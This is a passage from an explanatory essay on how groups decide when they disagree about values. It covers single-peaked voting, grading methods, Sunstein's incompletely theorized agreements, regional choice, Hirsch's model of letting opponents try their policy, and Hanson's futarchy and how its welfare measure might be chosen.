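Majority voting works well when the options lie on a single scale, such as how much to spend on hospitals, and each voter has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are above or below it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then ranks the options consistently, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. There is some evidence that discussion can bring people's preferences closer to this pattern.

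Voters can also provide more information than a ranking. If they grade each policy as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, the group can rank the policies by their middle grades. With an odd number of voters, this method meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, but it helps only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". The group could instead add up how much each person would gain or lose, but it would then have to decide how much one person's gain counts against another's loss, which is again a disagreement about weights.

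### Agreeing for different reasons

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, three people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, one because she thinks people have a duty to nature, another because species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because some species might provide medicines.

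Sunstein thinks judges depend on such agreements because they have to decide many cases quickly with colleagues whose principles differ from theirs. Starting from a shared principle may not help, since people who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. He quotes Justice Stephen Breyer, who said the US Sentencing Commission followed past practice because it couldn't work out a theory of punishment when good arguments pointed in opposite directions.

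These agreements can break down when the facts change. If biologists showed that a rare snail had no medical use and that its ecosystem would be fine without it, only the person who believes in a duty to nature would still have her reason to protect it. Legislators may also agree on a law by leaving its weights vague. If they can't agree on how much to spend on safety, they may require "a margin of safety" and let a regulatory agency decide what that means.

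### Leaving the choice to regions or individuals

Sometimes people don't need a common decision. If most people in the North give health a weight of 0.6 and most people in the South weight all three goods equally, the North can adopt A and the South can adopt B. For individuals, Sunstein favours rules that settle who is entitled to what but leave the outcome to the people concerned. For example, workers with a right to a day off might be free to sell it back to their employer if they value the money more than the time.

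This works less well when the effects of a choice cross borders. Suppose a clean-air rule takes 6 points from the region that adopts it and gives 4 points each to that region and its neighbour. If only one region adopts the rule, it loses 2 points and its neighbour gains 4. If both adopt it, each gains 2. But each region does better by not adopting it, whatever the other does, so neither will act without a binding agreement. Robert and Zeckhauser describe climate change as the classic case of this problem and conclude that only a coordinated response may be enough.

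Regional choice also leaves some people with a policy they oppose. A minority in the South may be unable to move, and children can't choose where they live. If a policy violates someone's basic rights, limiting it to one region doesn't make it acceptable to her.

### Letting opponents try their policy

Supporters of a disputed policy may learn that they were wrong when a region or an agency tries it. *Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch, 2016) presents a mathematical model of a superior and a subordinate who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. The superior often lets the subordinate follow his own plan, because he will work harder on a plan he believes in and the results will be more informative. Sometimes she does so even when she is sure he is wrong, so that failure will persuade him.

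Suppose a mayor and a police chief both want less crime. If the mayor imposes her plan, the chief carries it out half-heartedly and it prevents 40 crimes a year. If she lets him try his own plan first, it prevents none in the first year, but he then accepts her plan, which prevents 100 a year. Over two years, imposing her plan prevents 80 crimes, while letting him try his first prevents 100.

In *Why political disagreements over how the world works may be easier to solve*, a summary of the model, Hirsch warns that people who oppose the goal itself have a reason to sabotage a trial. Trials are also a poor way to settle disputes about wars, where failure does too much harm, or civil rights, where results are hard to measure. Even a safe trial can backfire. Many observers thought that John Boehner, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, let Tea Party Republicans shut down the government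 to show them that the tactic was futile. They became bolder instead, and Hirsch suggests that their goals may have differed from Boehner's.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government that would separate decisions about values from predictions about policies. Elected representatives would define a numerical measure of national welfare, and people would bet on how each proposed policy would affect it. A proposal would become law when the betting odds clearly indicated that it would raise welfare.

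Traders would make two kinds of bet on future welfare. One would count only if the government adopted the policy and the other only if it didn't, and traders would get their money back on the bets that didn't apply. If the market predicted a welfare score of 71 with the policy and 68 without it, the policy would become law. Hanson expects these forecasts to be good because people who know little will lose money and stop betting. He points out that betting markets have predicted American elections better than opinion polls, and sales of Hewlett-Packard printers better than the company's own forecasts.

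But the representatives still have to choose the measure of welfare, and even perfect forecasts can't settle that choice. Suppose traders predict all of A's and B's scores correctly. The market will still favour A if the official measure gives health a weight of 0.6, and B if it weights all three goods equally.

Hanson accepts that politics has to decide the weights. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he suggests that legislatures start with a discounted sum of future GDP and later add factors such as leisure, happiness and artistic achievement. Even the starting point needs a discount rate, and legislators would have to decide how much GDP each added factor is worth. In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, he considers several other ways to choose the measure, but each includes its own value judgement.

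| Method | A value judgement it includes |
|---|---|
| Add up the market value of citizenships, land and other national assets | What people can pay shows how much something matters |
| Ask random citizens to choose between packages of outcomes, and fit a formula to their answers | A hasty choice counts as much as a considered one |
| Have every citizen submit a formula that scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and add the formulas together | The gap between best and worst counts the same for everyone, however much they have at stake |
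| Add up citizens' yearly reports on how well their lives have gone | Foreigners and people not yet born don't count |

Once a number determines which laws pass, politicians and companies have a reason to raise it even in ways that don't improve anyone's life. Legislators could correct the measure, but Hanson sees traders' outstanding bets on older versions as a reason not to change it often. Voters might therefore have to live for years with weights that most of them no longer accept.
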